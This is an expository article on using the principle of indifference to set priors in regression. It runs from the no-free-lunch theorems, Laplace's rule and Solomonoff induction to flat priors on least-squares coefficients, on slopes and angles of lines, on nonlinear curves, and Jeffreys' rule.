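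Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who tries to predict, on three successive mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. So if the histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error rate of 1/2, and a rule that expects the next bowl to be like the last does no better than one that expects the opposite.

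Wolpert's example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods. The analyst holds back part of the data, tests how well each method predicts it, and picks the best. Under the uniform distribution, picking the worst does equally well on average.

The theorems depend on how the analyst scores errors. If a prediction is simply right or wrong, every guess at input 0 in the arithmetic example has an 18/19 chance of being wrong. Regression usually uses squared error instead, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems may fail for other ways of scoring. Treat the outputs as ordinary numbers from 0 to 18. If they are equally probable, their mean is 9 and their variance is 30, so the expected squared error of a guess c is

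30 + (c − 9)²

A guess of 9 has an expected error of 30, and a guess of 0 has an expected error of 111. Some methods are now better than others, but the best one is to guess 9 whatever the data. Using the three points to predict f(x) = x at all 16 unseen inputs gives an average expected error of about 64, more than twice that of always guessing 9.

How much this matters for real problems depends on whether anyone should accept the uniform distribution. Wolpert uses it mainly as a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't recommend it as a belief. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption absurd, because someone who has seen only black ravens would have to think a white one, or one half black and half white, as likely to come next as another black one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform distribution amounts to assuming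 that learning is impossible. But Wolpert points out that rejecting it isn't enough to justify any particular method. Anyone defending a method also has to argue that the actual distribution of problems favours it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any rule that makes predictions from data alone needs a built-in bias. They point out that many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, such as the family of straight lines in least squares. Learning theory can then show that a method does well relative to the best member of the family, but the user is still responsible for choosing the family.

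### Sequences of tosses and numbers of heads

Indifference doesn't always prevent learning. With three coin tosses, for example, an analyst could give equal weight to each of the eight sequences, or to each of the four possible numbers of heads and then divide each number's weight equally among its sequences. The second weighting allows learning, because the results of earlier tosses change the probabilities for later ones.

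| Heads in three tosses | Sequences | Weight of each sequence, if sequences are equal | Weight of each sequence, if numbers of heads are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two tosses are heads. If sequences have equal weight, the chance of a third head is still 1/2. If numbers of heads have equal weight, the two remaining sequences, HHH and HHT, have weights 1/4 and 1/12, so the chance is 3/4.

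For n tosses with k heads, equal weight on the number of heads gives each particular sequence the probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. Dividing the probability of that sequence followed by another head by the probability of the sequence itself gives

probability that the next toss is a head = (k+1)/(n+2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) derives it from a flat density on the coin's unknown chance of heads, which makes every number of heads equally probable. Laplace applied the rule to the sun, which he assumed had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the chance of its not rising tomorrow was 1 in 1,826,215.

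Rudolf Carnap generalised the two treatments of the coin in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). A state description specifies which individuals have which properties, as a sequence of tosses specifies which tosses were heads. A structure description specifies only how many individuals have each combination of properties. Carnap's measure m† gives equal weight to every state description. His measure m* gives equal weight to every structure description and divides each one's weight equally among its state descriptions. He rejected m† in favour of m* because m† makes learning from experience impossible.

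Carnap later included m* in a family of rules. For two outcomes that the analyst treats alike, Hutter's version of the formula is (k+α)/(n+2α). The analyst must choose α, which sets how quickly the rule learns, because symmetry between heads and tails does not determine it. Laplace's rule has α = 1 and gives a 92% chance of another head after ten heads in ten tosses, while α = 100 gives 52%. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches m†, and the probability stays at 1/2. With α = 0, the only choice that gives the same predictions however the outcomes are grouped, the rule treats another head as certain after a single head.

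In regression, m* has the further weakness of treating all inputs as interchangeable, so a measurement at one input has the same bearing on its neighbour as on an input far away. The version of Laplace's rule for 19 outputs is (count + 1)/(n + 19), where count is the number of times an output has appeared in n observations. After observing f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, the rule gives the outputs 4, 8 and 11 a probability of 2/22 each at input 0, and every other output 1/22. The probability that f(0) = 0 has fallen from 1/19 to 1/22, even though all three points lie on the line f(x) = x. An analyst using this prior learns which outputs are common, but not how the output depends on the input.

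### Why some laws need more weight

Laplace's rule also prevents the confirmation of exact laws. Hutter's example is the law that all ravens are black. If the first n ravens are black, the probability that the next j are black too is (n+1)/(n+j+1), which falls towards zero as j grows. If there are a million ravens in the world and the first thousand observed are black, the probability that all of them are black is only about 0.1%. This happens because a flat density gives zero probability to the proportion of black ravens being exactly 1, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Yet scientists become confident in general laws after seeing a tiny fraction of the cases.

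In the early 1920s, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who later devised Jeffreys' rule, argued that observations can make an exact law probable only if it has a positive probability beforehand. But there are infinitely many possible laws, even if each has to be a differential equation with whole-number coefficients. If all of them had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. So the probabilities must be unequal and form a series with a finite sum, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They proposed giving the larger probabilities to the simpler laws.

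The extra weight can be very small. In the arithmetic example, suppose the prior gives f(x) = x an extra probability of one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over all 19¹⁹ functions. Each observation that matches f(x) = x multiplies its odds against the uniform part of the prior by 19. Its probability is 0.7% after three matching observations, 71% after five and 98% after six.

But the requirement of a finite sum doesn't determine which laws should get the extra weight. It implies that fewer than a thousand laws can have a prior probability above 1/1000, so in any list of all the laws the probabilities must eventually become small, but any law could come first. If the analyst gave the prior of one in a million to x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) instead of x, that function would gain from matching observations at the same rate. The three observations at 4, 8 and 11 match both functions, so they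 don't favor either one. The preference for simple laws is therefore a separate assumption, and it needs a definition of simplicity.

### Indifference over programs

Solomonoff's prior supplies such a definition. It gives a hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long the weight 2^(−K). To apply it to regression, Rathmanner and Hutter write the data as one sequence, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, ending with a new input, and ask what comes next.

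Hutter shows that these weights can come from indifference applied to programs instead of functions. He treats all strings of l bits as equally probable and runs each one on a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer. If a program is ℓ bits long, the remaining l − ℓ bits of the string are padding, so 2^(l−ℓ) of the 2^l strings begin with that program, a share of 2^(−ℓ). A 20-bit program therefore has about a billion times the weight of a 50-bit one. Hutter observes that the no-free-lunch theorems also start from a uniform distribution, but learning becomes possible here because the strings are first run on a universal computer.

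The resulting guarantee is strong in the long run. Define the error of each prediction as 1 minus the probability it gave the correct next symbol. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the errors over the entire infinite sequence add up to at most about 69, but the bound doesn't restrict when they occur.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that the equal weights on bit strings have much to do with this success. The computer's input could come from tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one. With suitable choices of universal computer, this produces exactly the same class of priors, although a program's weight then depends less directly on its length. He attributes the long-run guarantee to giving every computable hypothesis some positive weight, rather than to preferring simple ones.

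### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a run of ten zeros. In an ordinary language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language Neth calls "gruesome", whose basic operations favour the switch, the program that prints only zeros is longer. Both languages can express every program, and nothing in Solomonoff's theory makes either one the right choice. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that, for sequences of any fixed length, one can get any probabilities by choosing a suitable universal computer. An analyst with a fixed amount of regression data could therefore get any prediction by choosing the language.

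Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the choice of universal computer stops mattering as data accumulate, because analysts who choose differently almost surely converge on the same predictions. Another problem is that no algorithm can calculate the prior, to which defenders reply that computable methods can approximate it. Neth's dilemma is that defenders can't rely on both replies.

The argument starts from a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, we can build a computable sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence, and gives the whole sequence probability zero. Every computable approximation to Solomonoff's prior therefore rules out some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences,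 in which case they are not guaranteed to converge. Neth adds that shared evidence may even drive them towards maximum disagreement.

Sterkenburg makes a related objection to treating Solomonoff's prior as an ideal to approximate. For any computable method, someone can design a universal computer that makes the method count as an approximation. The goal of approximating the ideal therefore rules out no computable method, and arguing for a particular computer means arguing for a particular bias.

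### Information vantage points

Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) agree that simplicity depends on the language, and they propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. Information is accessible if a short string can point to it. Writing out the whole text specifies *Hamlet*, but a compressed file is shorter, a command that downloads the play is shorter still, and the title is enough for someone who owns a copy. How short the pointer can be depends on what the person already has, which Ebtekar and colleagues call the person's information vantage point.

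Formally, they give the universal computer an extra tape, q, that contains all the available information, including programming languages, software and past data. The new prior probability of a sequence is the chance that a random program with access to q produces it. They score predictions by log loss, which adds a penalty of log(1/probability) for each symbol that occurs. For every rival predictor and every sequence of data, they prove that

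loss under the new prior − loss of the rival ≤ information about the data in the rival's code but not in q + a constant

The constant depends only on the universal computer. They also prove that no short program can create such information, so a rival method can do much better only if its code already contains part of the answer. In the arithmetic example, it is easy to write a method that settles on f(x) = x after one observation, but a method that settles on x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) before the third observation would have to contain information equivalent to the observations.

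Adding material to q doesn't always help. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book. Directions to a book in it would generally be as long as the book itself, so owning the library wouldn't make any book more accessible. A list of every function with equal weights is useless for the same reason.

Sterkenburg and Neth were criticising the older theory, before this proposal appeared, but their objections still apply in part. The vantage point makes the choice of language less arbitrary, because q records what the analyst actually has. However, the theorem holds for any q, including one full of software that makes the gruesome continuation easy to specify. An analyst with that software would expect the zeros to stop, and would have the same guarantee. The result about learning from past problems also means that the analyst can't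 justify q by the past success of the methods it contains. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better, and they accept that the predictions may be inaccurate.

The new prior also remains impossible to compute, and they don't analyze the trade-off between computing time and accuracy. By Neth's argument, two analysts with the same information but different computable approximations might never agree. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to accept that every workable method has a bias, and to ask which kinds of data that bias suits.

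## Flat priors on the coefficients of a linear model

Equal weight on every function makes learning impossible, so an analyst who wants to make predictions has to start with a smaller family of functions. This is usually a linear model, in which the unknown function is a weighted sum of known functions and only the weights, called coefficients, are uncertain. A flat prior on the coefficients is the oldest use of indifference in regression. It gives the same answers as ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors.

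### Gauss's argument for least squares

Carl Friedrich Gauss published the argument in 1809, in *Theoria motus*, a book on the orbits of planets and comets. He had more observations than unknown orbital elements, and the observations contained errors, so no orbit fitted them all exactly. D'Agostini (2020), in *The Gauss' Bayes Factor*, follows his reasoning through the original text:

1. Any trial values of the unknowns imply a value for each observation. If φ is the probability density of an error and the errors are independent, the density of the whole set of observations is the product of φ over all the misses. Gauss called this product Ω.
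2. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand, and an event has probability h under one and h′ under the other. After the event, their probabilities are in the ratio h to h′. Gauss proved this by counting equally possible cases and striking out those in which the event doesn't happen.
3. Gauss supposed that there were no other data about the unknowns and "therefore" that all their values "were equally probable previous to the observations". Their probability after the observations is then proportional to Ω.

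The third step applies the principle of indifference to quantities that run from minus infinity to infinity. D'Agostini points out that Gauss's proof needs only one more line to cover hypotheses with unequal prior probabilities. He thinks Gauss left it out because Gauss didn't need the general case, and he considers the flat prior very reasonable when observations provide much more information than anyone had before making them.

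To get from Ω to least squares, Gauss needed a formula for φ. He assumed that when someone measures a single quantity several times with equal care, the average is its most probable value. With a flat prior, this means that Ω must peak at the average for every set of measurements. So whenever a set of deviations from the average sums to zero, the derivatives of log φ at those deviations must also sum to zero. For a smooth φ, this happens only if the derivative is proportional to the deviation, which makes φ the normal density. With normal errors, Ω is largest where the sum of squared residuals is smallest.

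Historians of statistics have criticised this derivation as circular, and Waterhouse (1990) discusses the criticism in *Gauss's first argument for least squares*. The average is the least-squares estimate of a single quantity, so Gauss assumed his conclusion in the simplest case. His argument does extend the result from one unknown to many, but it uses the flat prior twice, first to find the error law and then to find the orbit.

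### The posterior when the noise level is unknown

Gauss's result gives the most probable coefficients. The modern version, which Hitchcock (2012) works through in *The Bayesian Linear Regression Model*, also gives their uncertainty and treats the size of the noise as unknown. The model is y = Xβ + noise, where y holds the n measurements, β holds the p coefficients, and X is a table with one row per measurement and one column per coefficient. For a straight line, p = 2, and X has a column of ones and a column of inputs. The noise is normal with unknown standard deviation σ, and the prior density is constant in β and proportional to 1/σ.

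The least-squares estimate is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Its misses are at right angles to every column of X, so the sum of squares for any other β splits into two parts:

‖y − Xβ‖² = (n − p)s² + (β − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(β − β̂)

Here s² is the sum of squared misses at β̂ divided by n − p. Multiplying the normal likelihood by the prior gives

posterior ∝ σ^(−n−1) · exp( −[(n − p)s² + (β − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(β − β̂)] / 2σ² )

For any fixed σ this is a normal density in β with mean β̂ and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Integrating over σ leaves

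posterior of β ∝ [ (n − p)s² + (β − β̂)ᵀXᵀX(β − β̂) ]^(−n/2)

which is a multivariate t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. A t distribution looks like a normal one but has heavier tails, especially when the degrees of freedom are few. Each coefficient has its own t distribution, with its centre at the least-squares estimate and the usual standard error as its scale.

A 95% Bayesian interval for a coefficient therefore has the same endpoints as the 95% confidence interval from a standard regression program. *Introduction to Bayesian Regression*, a textbook chapter, shows this agreement in a regression that predicts body fat from waist measurements for 252 men. But the Bayesian interval contains the coefficient with 95% probability given these data and this prior, while the confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

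When the noise level is unknown, the posterior is proper only if n is greater than p. Fitting a straight line then takes three measurements, because two points lie exactly on some line and leave no residuals from which to estimate the noise. When the noise level is known, two measurements at different inputs are enough.

### The symmetries that select the prior

Suppose a colleague subtracts a known line from the data before fitting. All the coefficients shift by known amounts and the noise stays the same. If the analyst and the colleague know equally little about their coefficients, they should use the same prior density, and only a constant density is unchanged by every such shift.

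The factor 1/σ comes from requiring the prior to keep the same form when the unit of y changes. Measuring y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies σ by 100, and the argument Jaynes gave for the unknown rate of random events then yields a prior proportional to 1/σ, which is flat on log σ.

However, changing the unit of y also multiplies every coefficient by 100. If the prior must keep exactly the same density when all p + 1 parameters change together, the change-of-variables formula requires 1/σ^(p+1), which is also what Jeffreys' rule gives for all the parameters jointly. The constant of an improper prior has no effect, so an analyst who asks only that the density keep its form up to a constant could use any power of σ. The choice matters when data are scarce. A power of −a leads to n − p + a − 1 degrees of freedom, and for a straight line the 95% intervals are as follows:

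| Prior on σ | Degrees of freedom, 5 points | Half-width, 5 points | Half-width, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 2 | 5.27 standard errors | 2.03 standard errors |
| 1/σ | 3 | 3.18 standard errors | 2.01 standard errors |
| 1/σ³ | 5 | 1.99 standard errors | 1.97 standard errors |

Jeffreys rejected the higher power of 1/σ. Kass and Wasserman explain that, with that prior, the degrees of freedom depend only on the number of observations. For the same sample mean and pooled variance, someone who estimated ten means from 30 observations would then be no less certain about each of them than someone who estimated only one. Jeffreys instead treated σ separately from the coefficients, which leads back to the prior 1/σ. Kass and Wasserman also report that, in problems with this kind of symmetry, the corresponding prior makes posterior probabilities agree with success rates in repeated sampling.

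*On Bayesian Data Analysis* (Robert and Rousseau, 2018) illustrates the problem with the higher power using many groups that share one noise variance, each with its own mean and two measurements. With k groups, the joint rule gives the prior 1/σ^(k+1). As the number of groups grows, the estimated variance then converges to half the true value, whereas with 1/σ it converges to the true value. Statisticians therefore preferred 1/σ partly for how the resulting estimates behave, and not only because of the symmetries.

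The constant density on β stays flat under every invertible linear change of the coefficients, as it did when the origin of a line moved, because the determinant of such a change is constant. An analyst comparing two groups can therefore use the two means, or one mean and the difference, and get the same predictions. Likewise, fitting a quadratic curve with the terms 1, x and x² gives the same predictions as using 1, x − 10 and (x − 10)². But the density may not stay flat under a nonlinear change, and some familiar descriptions of a line are not linear in its slope.

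### Slope and angle

A flat prior on [−10, 10] for the slope m of a line y = b + mx gives 90% probability to lines steeper than 45 degrees, because slopes between −1 and 1 take up only a tenth of the range. Widening the range to [−1000, 1000] to seem less committed raises this probability to 99.9%. *Assigning probabilities (I)*, a set of course notes, illustrates the effect by drawing 100 lines with slopes spread uniformly from 0 to 10, most of them close to vertical. *Data analysis recipes* (2010), a guide to fitting lines, objects that treating all slopes equally puts "way too much attention" on angles near the vertical. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still puts a flat prior from 0 to 5 on the slope of a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. It describes this range as favouring none of the slopes, although the prior gives 80% probability to slopes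 above 1.

An obvious alternative is a flat prior on the angle θ between the line and the x-axis. Since θ = arctan m, the change-of-variables formula gives

density of m = (1/π) · dθ/dm = 1 / ( π(1 + m²) )

Half the probability now lies on lines steeper than 45 degrees. Rotating the axes adds a constant to θ, so a flat density on θ keeps its form. Leonard (2011), in *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship*, notes that no other density on the slope keeps its form under rotation.

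That takes care of the slope, but a line also has a position. The intercept b is the height at which the line crosses the y-axis, and rotating the axes changes it. The perpendicular distance from the origin to the line, b⊥ = b cos θ, doesn't change apart from its sign. *Data analysis recipes* therefore recommends a prior that is flat in both θ and b⊥. To express it in terms of m and b, multiply the two derivatives:

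dθ/dm = 1/(1 + m²)

db⊥/db = cos θ = 1/√(1 + m²)

density of (m, b) ∝ (1 + m²)^(−3/2)

| Quantities with a flat density | Density of m | Probability of a line steeper than 45° |
|---|---|---|
| m from −10 to 10, and b | 1/20 | 90% |
| θ and b | 1 / (π(1 + m²)) | 50% |
| θ and b⊥ | 1 / (2(1 + m²)^(3/2)) | 29% |

The 29% figure depends on which lines are counted. The prior on position has an infinite total, so a percentage only makes sense when the lines are restricted to a set with a finite total. The same prior gives 29% steeper than 45 degrees among lines that cross the y-axis within a fixed range of heights, and 50% among lines that pass within a fixed distance of the origin. The second figure is 50% because θ and b⊥ are independent and the prior on θ is flat.

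Jaynes found the same prior for straws tossed at a circle. Pihajoki (2017), in *A geometric approach to non-linear correlations with intrinsic scatter*, obtains it by requiring that the prior stay the same when the axes are rotated or shifted.

VanderPlas (2014), in *Frequentism and Bayesianism*, reaches it from a different symmetry. Someone could just as well write the line as x = b′ + m′y, where m′ = 1/m and b′ = −b/m. The determinant for this change is 1/|m|³. If neither variable has a special role, the same density function must serve for both versions, which requires

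p(b, m) = p(−b/m, 1/m) / |m|³

and (1 + m²)^(−3/2) satisfies the equation. So do other functions, including |m|^(−3/2), and the swap therefore doesn't determine the prior without help from the rotations.

Some teaching material confuses the two densities. For example, the online tutorial *Parameter estimation example* attributes (1 + m²)^(−3/2) to a flat prior on the angle alone. With a flat intercept, a flat angle gives (1 + m²)^(−1), which doesn't satisfy the swap equation. The extra factor of (1 + m²)^(−1/2) comes from making the prior flat in the perpendicular offset instead of the intercept.

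### The angle depends on the units

The angle of a line on a graph depends on the scales of the axes, so a flat prior on the angle depends on the units of measurement. If a line predicts weight in kilograms from height in centimetres, a flat prior on its angle gives a probability of 50% to slopes steeper than 1 kg per cm. If height is in metres, the same slope is 100 kg per m, and a flat prior on the new angle gives steeper slopes a probability of only 0.6%. With a prior density proportional to (1 + m²)^(−3/2) on the slope m, the same change of units reduces the probability from 29% to 0.005%.

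A flat prior on the slope m stays flat under a change of units, because the change only multiplies m by a constant. It does not stay flat when someone rotates the axes or swaps the variables. A flat prior on the line's angle does, but it changes with the units.

A prior can satisfy both the swap and the changes of unit. If it depends only on the slope and keeps its form under every change of unit, it must be a power of |m|, and the swap equation then fixes the exponent at −3/2. But the integral of |m|^(−3/2) near m = 0 is infinite. Noisy data never completely rule out a slope of zero, so the integral of the posterior is also infinite, however many measurements there are.

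Pihajoki proposes fixing the units, or more generally a rule for measuring distance between points on the graph, before the analysis starts. He acknowledges that in some problems, such as relating a galaxy's brightness to the speeds of its stars, it is reasonable to ask whether a distance that combines the two quantities makes sense. Taking logarithms of both variables helps, because changing a unit then only shifts the axis. But Leonard notes that the axis can still be rescaled. Biologists who relate a sapling's height to the size of its base can use the diameter or the area. Area is proportional to the square of the diameter, so switching from diameter to area stretches the logarithmic axis by a factor of two. Leonard proposes dividing the slope by the ratio of the two standard deviations in the sample and putting the angle prior on the result. This makes the units irrelevant, but the prior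 then depends on the data.

### How much data it takes

When data are plentiful, these differences between priors on the slope hardly matter. In a simple case, half of n measurements are at x = 0 and half at x = 1, and the noise has a known standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the slope is then 2/√n. Suppose the least-squares slope comes out at exactly 2 each time. The posterior mean of the slope is:

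| n | Standard error | Flat in m and b | Flat in θ and b | Flat in θ and b⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

With four measurements the choice of prior can halve the estimate. With 100 it moves the estimate by at most a quarter of a standard error. Once the standard error is small, the shift is close to the squared standard error times the derivative of the log prior, or

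−2m/(1 + m²) · (standard error)² for a flat angle

and one and a half times as much when b⊥ is flat too. The squared standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error itself shrinks only as 1/√n, so the shift becomes negligible beside the remaining uncertainty.

The dependence on units also shrinks as the number of measurements grows. If the analyst in this example measures x in units a tenth the size, so that the inputs are 0 and 10, the least-squares slope becomes 0.2. With four measurements, the flat-angle prior then gives a posterior mean of 0.196, which is 1.96 in the old units, compared with 1.28 when x was measured in the old units. With 400 measurements, the two results agree to within half a percent.

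Published examples fit this pattern. *Parameter estimation example* compares the flat prior with the prior (1 + m²)^(−3/2) and finds that the posteriors are almost the same for 20 points with little noise but clearly different for three very noisy points. In the power-law example from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, the posterior mean is 2.27 with a standard deviation of 0.10. By the formula above, a flat prior on the angle would lower the mean by less than 0.01.

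VanderPlas fits a line to 20 simulated points with three software packages, using the (1 + m²)^(−3/2) prior. The least-squares slope is 0.448 with a standard error of 0.069, so this prior should lower the estimate by only about 0.006. His code for one package mistakenly computes the slope as sin θ instead of tan θ, which makes the prior flat on slopes between −1 and 1. The code therefore compares two priors by accident, and the three packages still give very similar results.

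### Regressing y on x, or x on y

We cannot determine which variable to treat as noisy by collecting more data. Ordinary regression of y on x minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line, while regressing x on y minimises the sum of the squared horizontal distances. When both lines are drawn on the same graph, the second is steeper by a factor of 1/r², where r is the correlation. *Line-fitting by distance* (2003), a set of lecture notes, proves that the two lines agree only when every point lies exactly on a line.

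The estimated slope can depend heavily on which distances the fit minimises. In *Straight Line Through Data*, Trefethen estimated the exponent α in weight = C · heightᵅ by fitting a line to the logarithms. Least squares gave about 1.8, while minimising the perpendicular distances gave about 8.6. Those two figures imply a correlation of about 0.45, so regressing log height on log weight would have given an exponent of about 9.

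The vertical fit is appropriate for predicting weight from height. Its shallower slope reflects Francis Galton's observation, which Trefethen recalls, that someone extreme in one measurement will probably be less extreme in another. The vertical fit becomes a problem when the slope is meant to describe a relation between two quantities that are both measured with error. For example, astronomers relate the masses of giant black holes to the speeds of the stars around them. Pihajoki found a slope of about 6 with a method that treats the two variables alike, whereas others usually report 4 to 5 for the same data.

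Fitting a line by perpendicular distances has the same weakness as the angle, though it looks like a neutral compromise. Leonard notes that the fitted line stays the same when the variables are swapped but changes with the units, a flaw that the statistician Abraham Wald criticised in 1940. Ordinary least squares is unaffected by a change of units, but gives a different line when the variables are swapped.

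If the measured xᵢ contains an error, the true input ξᵢ is unknown and needs a prior too. If that prior is flat and the errors in x and y have variances σx² and σy², integrating over ξᵢ leaves a normal density for the residual yᵢ − b − mxᵢ, with variance σy² + m²σx². When neither variance is known, only their combined effect on the residuals matters, and the best fit is the regression of y on x. Leonard, following the econometrician Arnold Zellner, explains that a flat prior spreads the true inputs over an infinite range, so any error in x is negligible by comparison.

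If the analyst instead puts the flat prior on the true heights ηᵢ = b + mξᵢ, each data point contributes an extra factor of |m|, because an interval of ξᵢ corresponds to an interval of ηᵢ that is |m| times as long. The best fit then becomes the regression of x on y. The data eventually outweigh a prior on the slope, which enters the posterior only once, but they don't outweigh the prior on true positions, because n points contribute a factor of |m|ⁿ. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal spreads in x and y, the flat prior on ξᵢ gives a slope of 0.90 and the flat prior on ηᵢ gives 1.11, regardless of the number of points.

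*Marginalised Normal Regression* (2023) calls the prior on the true inputs "the crucial question" in fitting a line when both variables have errors. One option it considers is a normal prior whose mean and width the analyst infers along with the line. *Improved constraints on cosmological parameters from SNIa data* (2011) describes a similar method, which Stephen Gull published in 1989, and tests it on 300 simulated points. Gull's method still applies indifference to the parameters of the prior, with a flat prior on the centre of the true values and on the logarithm of their spread.

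These methods require the sizes of the measurement errors. When they are unknown for both variables, the normal model has six unknown parameters, but the sample provides only five statistics for estimating them: two means, two variances and a covariance. Leonard's symmetric prior still gives a usable posterior for the slope. This posterior covers the interval between the two regression slopes and falls off quickly outside it, but its width doesn't shrink to zero however many data points there are.

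## Flat priors on the parameters of a curve

In a linear model, raising a coefficient by one unit changes the fitted heights by the same amounts whatever its starting value, but in a nonlinear model the effect depends on the starting value. Equal steps in a parameter can therefore change the curve by very different amounts, and a flat prior on that parameter can put nearly all its probability on one kind of shape.

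### Exponential decay

The curve f(x) = exp(−θx) starts at height 1 and falls towards 0 at a rate set by θ. Suppose an analyst knows only that θ lies between 0 and 100, and uses a flat density over that range. The curve is below 0.01 at x = 1 whenever θ is greater than log 100, about 4.6. The prior probability of a fall this steep is therefore 95.4%, and raising the upper limit to 1,000 makes it 99.5%. Dropping the limit makes the posterior improper, because noisy data never completely rule out curves that are almost zero by the first measurement.

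Another analyst might describe the same curves by their half-life, log 2/θ, which is the value of x where the height has halved. If θ lies between 0.01 and 100, the half-life lies between about 0.007 and 69. A flat density on the half-life implies a density proportional to 1/θ² on the decay rate θ. This gives the steep fall a probability of only 0.2%, and it gives a probability of one half to curves that have lost less than 2% of their height by x = 1.

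*Functional Uniform Priors for Nonlinear Modelling* (Bornkamp, 2011) uses a milder version, with a flat prior on θ from 0 to 5 and x running from 0 to 10. That range of θ covers almost every shape the curve can take, but the middle value, θ = 2.5, gives a curve that has lost half its height by x = 0.28.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome, such as heart disease, through its log odds:

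log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + βx

A seemingly vague normal prior on α, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, puts about 65% of its weight on values of p below 0.01 or above 0.99 at x = 0, because p is that extreme whenever α is more than 4.6 away from zero. A flat prior on p would put 2% of its weight there. Robert and Rousseau show that a flat density on p becomes e^α/(1 + e^α)² on the log odds, a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of only 1.8.

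The slope can make this much worse. *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (Kamary and Robert, 2014) discusses an example by Seaman and colleagues in which the curve gives the probability of heart disease, x is a person's age, and both coefficients have normal priors with standard deviation 25. Most curves drawn from that prior stay near 0 or 1. At age 50, the probability is below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 99.7% of all curves drawn.

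Kamary and Robert think the danger is smaller than Seaman and colleagues suggest, because different vague priors often lead to similar posteriors. They test this on 200 Swiss banknotes, using a note's length to predict whether it is counterfeit. A flat prior on both coefficients, Jeffreys' prior and a normal prior scaled to the inputs all give a posterior mean for the intercept α between 236 and 238, close to the maximum-likelihood estimate of 233. But the normal prior with standard deviation 25 gives 19. This prior is far from vague here, because the two outcomes are equally likely at a length of about 214, and a line through that point with the estimated slope has a very large intercept at length zero. Measuring length from 214 would bring the intercept close to zero and remove most of the conflict between the prior and the data.

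### Jeffreys' rule

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that leads to the same prior whichever parameter the analyst uses. It starts from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to a small change in θ:

I(θ) = average of ( d log p(y given θ) / dθ )²

The average runs over the data that θ would produce. Jeffreys' rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(θ).

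To check the invariance, let φ be a smooth one-to-one function of θ. By the chain rule, the derivative of log p with respect to φ is its derivative with respect to θ, times dθ/dφ. That last factor doesn't depend on the data, so it comes out of the average:

I(φ) = I(θ) · (dθ/dφ)²

√I(φ) = √I(θ) · |dθ/dφ|

The second line is the change-of-variables formula for a density, so applying the rule to the half-life gives the same prior over curves as applying it to the decay rate. With several parameters, I is a matrix and the rule uses the square root of its determinant.

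The rule still relies on a notion of size. Kass and Wasserman explain that it uses Fisher information to measure distance between probability distributions, and gives equal probability to regions of equal volume. Cerquides (2021), in *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is p. The Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the possible coins can be placed along a quarter of a circle of radius 2, with Jeffreys' prior spread evenly along the arc. The prior gives 20% of the probability to values of p from 0 to 0.1 but only 6% to values from 0.5 to 0.6, because the same difference in p is easier to detect from data when p is near 0 or 1.

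For a logistic model with only an intercept, Jeffreys' prior puts 13% of its weight on probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99. The prior is still proper when the model also has inputs. *Progression to the mean* (2026) describes it as pulling predictions mildly towards 0.5, which helps in small samples and when an input separates the two outcomes perfectly.

### A prior that depends on where the measurements are

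For regression with normal noise of known standard deviation σ, the Fisher information is

I(θ) = Σᵢ ( df(xᵢ)/dθ )² / σ²

Jeffreys' rule thus gives equal probability to equal changes in the predicted heights, but only at the inputs the experimenter measures. If the experimenter measures the exponential curve once, at x₁, the prior density of θ is proportional to exp(−θx₁), which is equivalent to a flat density on the curve's height at x₁.

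| Where the measurement is | Jeffreys' prior on θ | Probability that the curve is below 0.01 at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.1 · exp(−0.1θ) | 63% |
| x = 1 | exp(−θ) | 1% |
| x = 10 | 10 · exp(−10θ) | 10⁻²⁰ |

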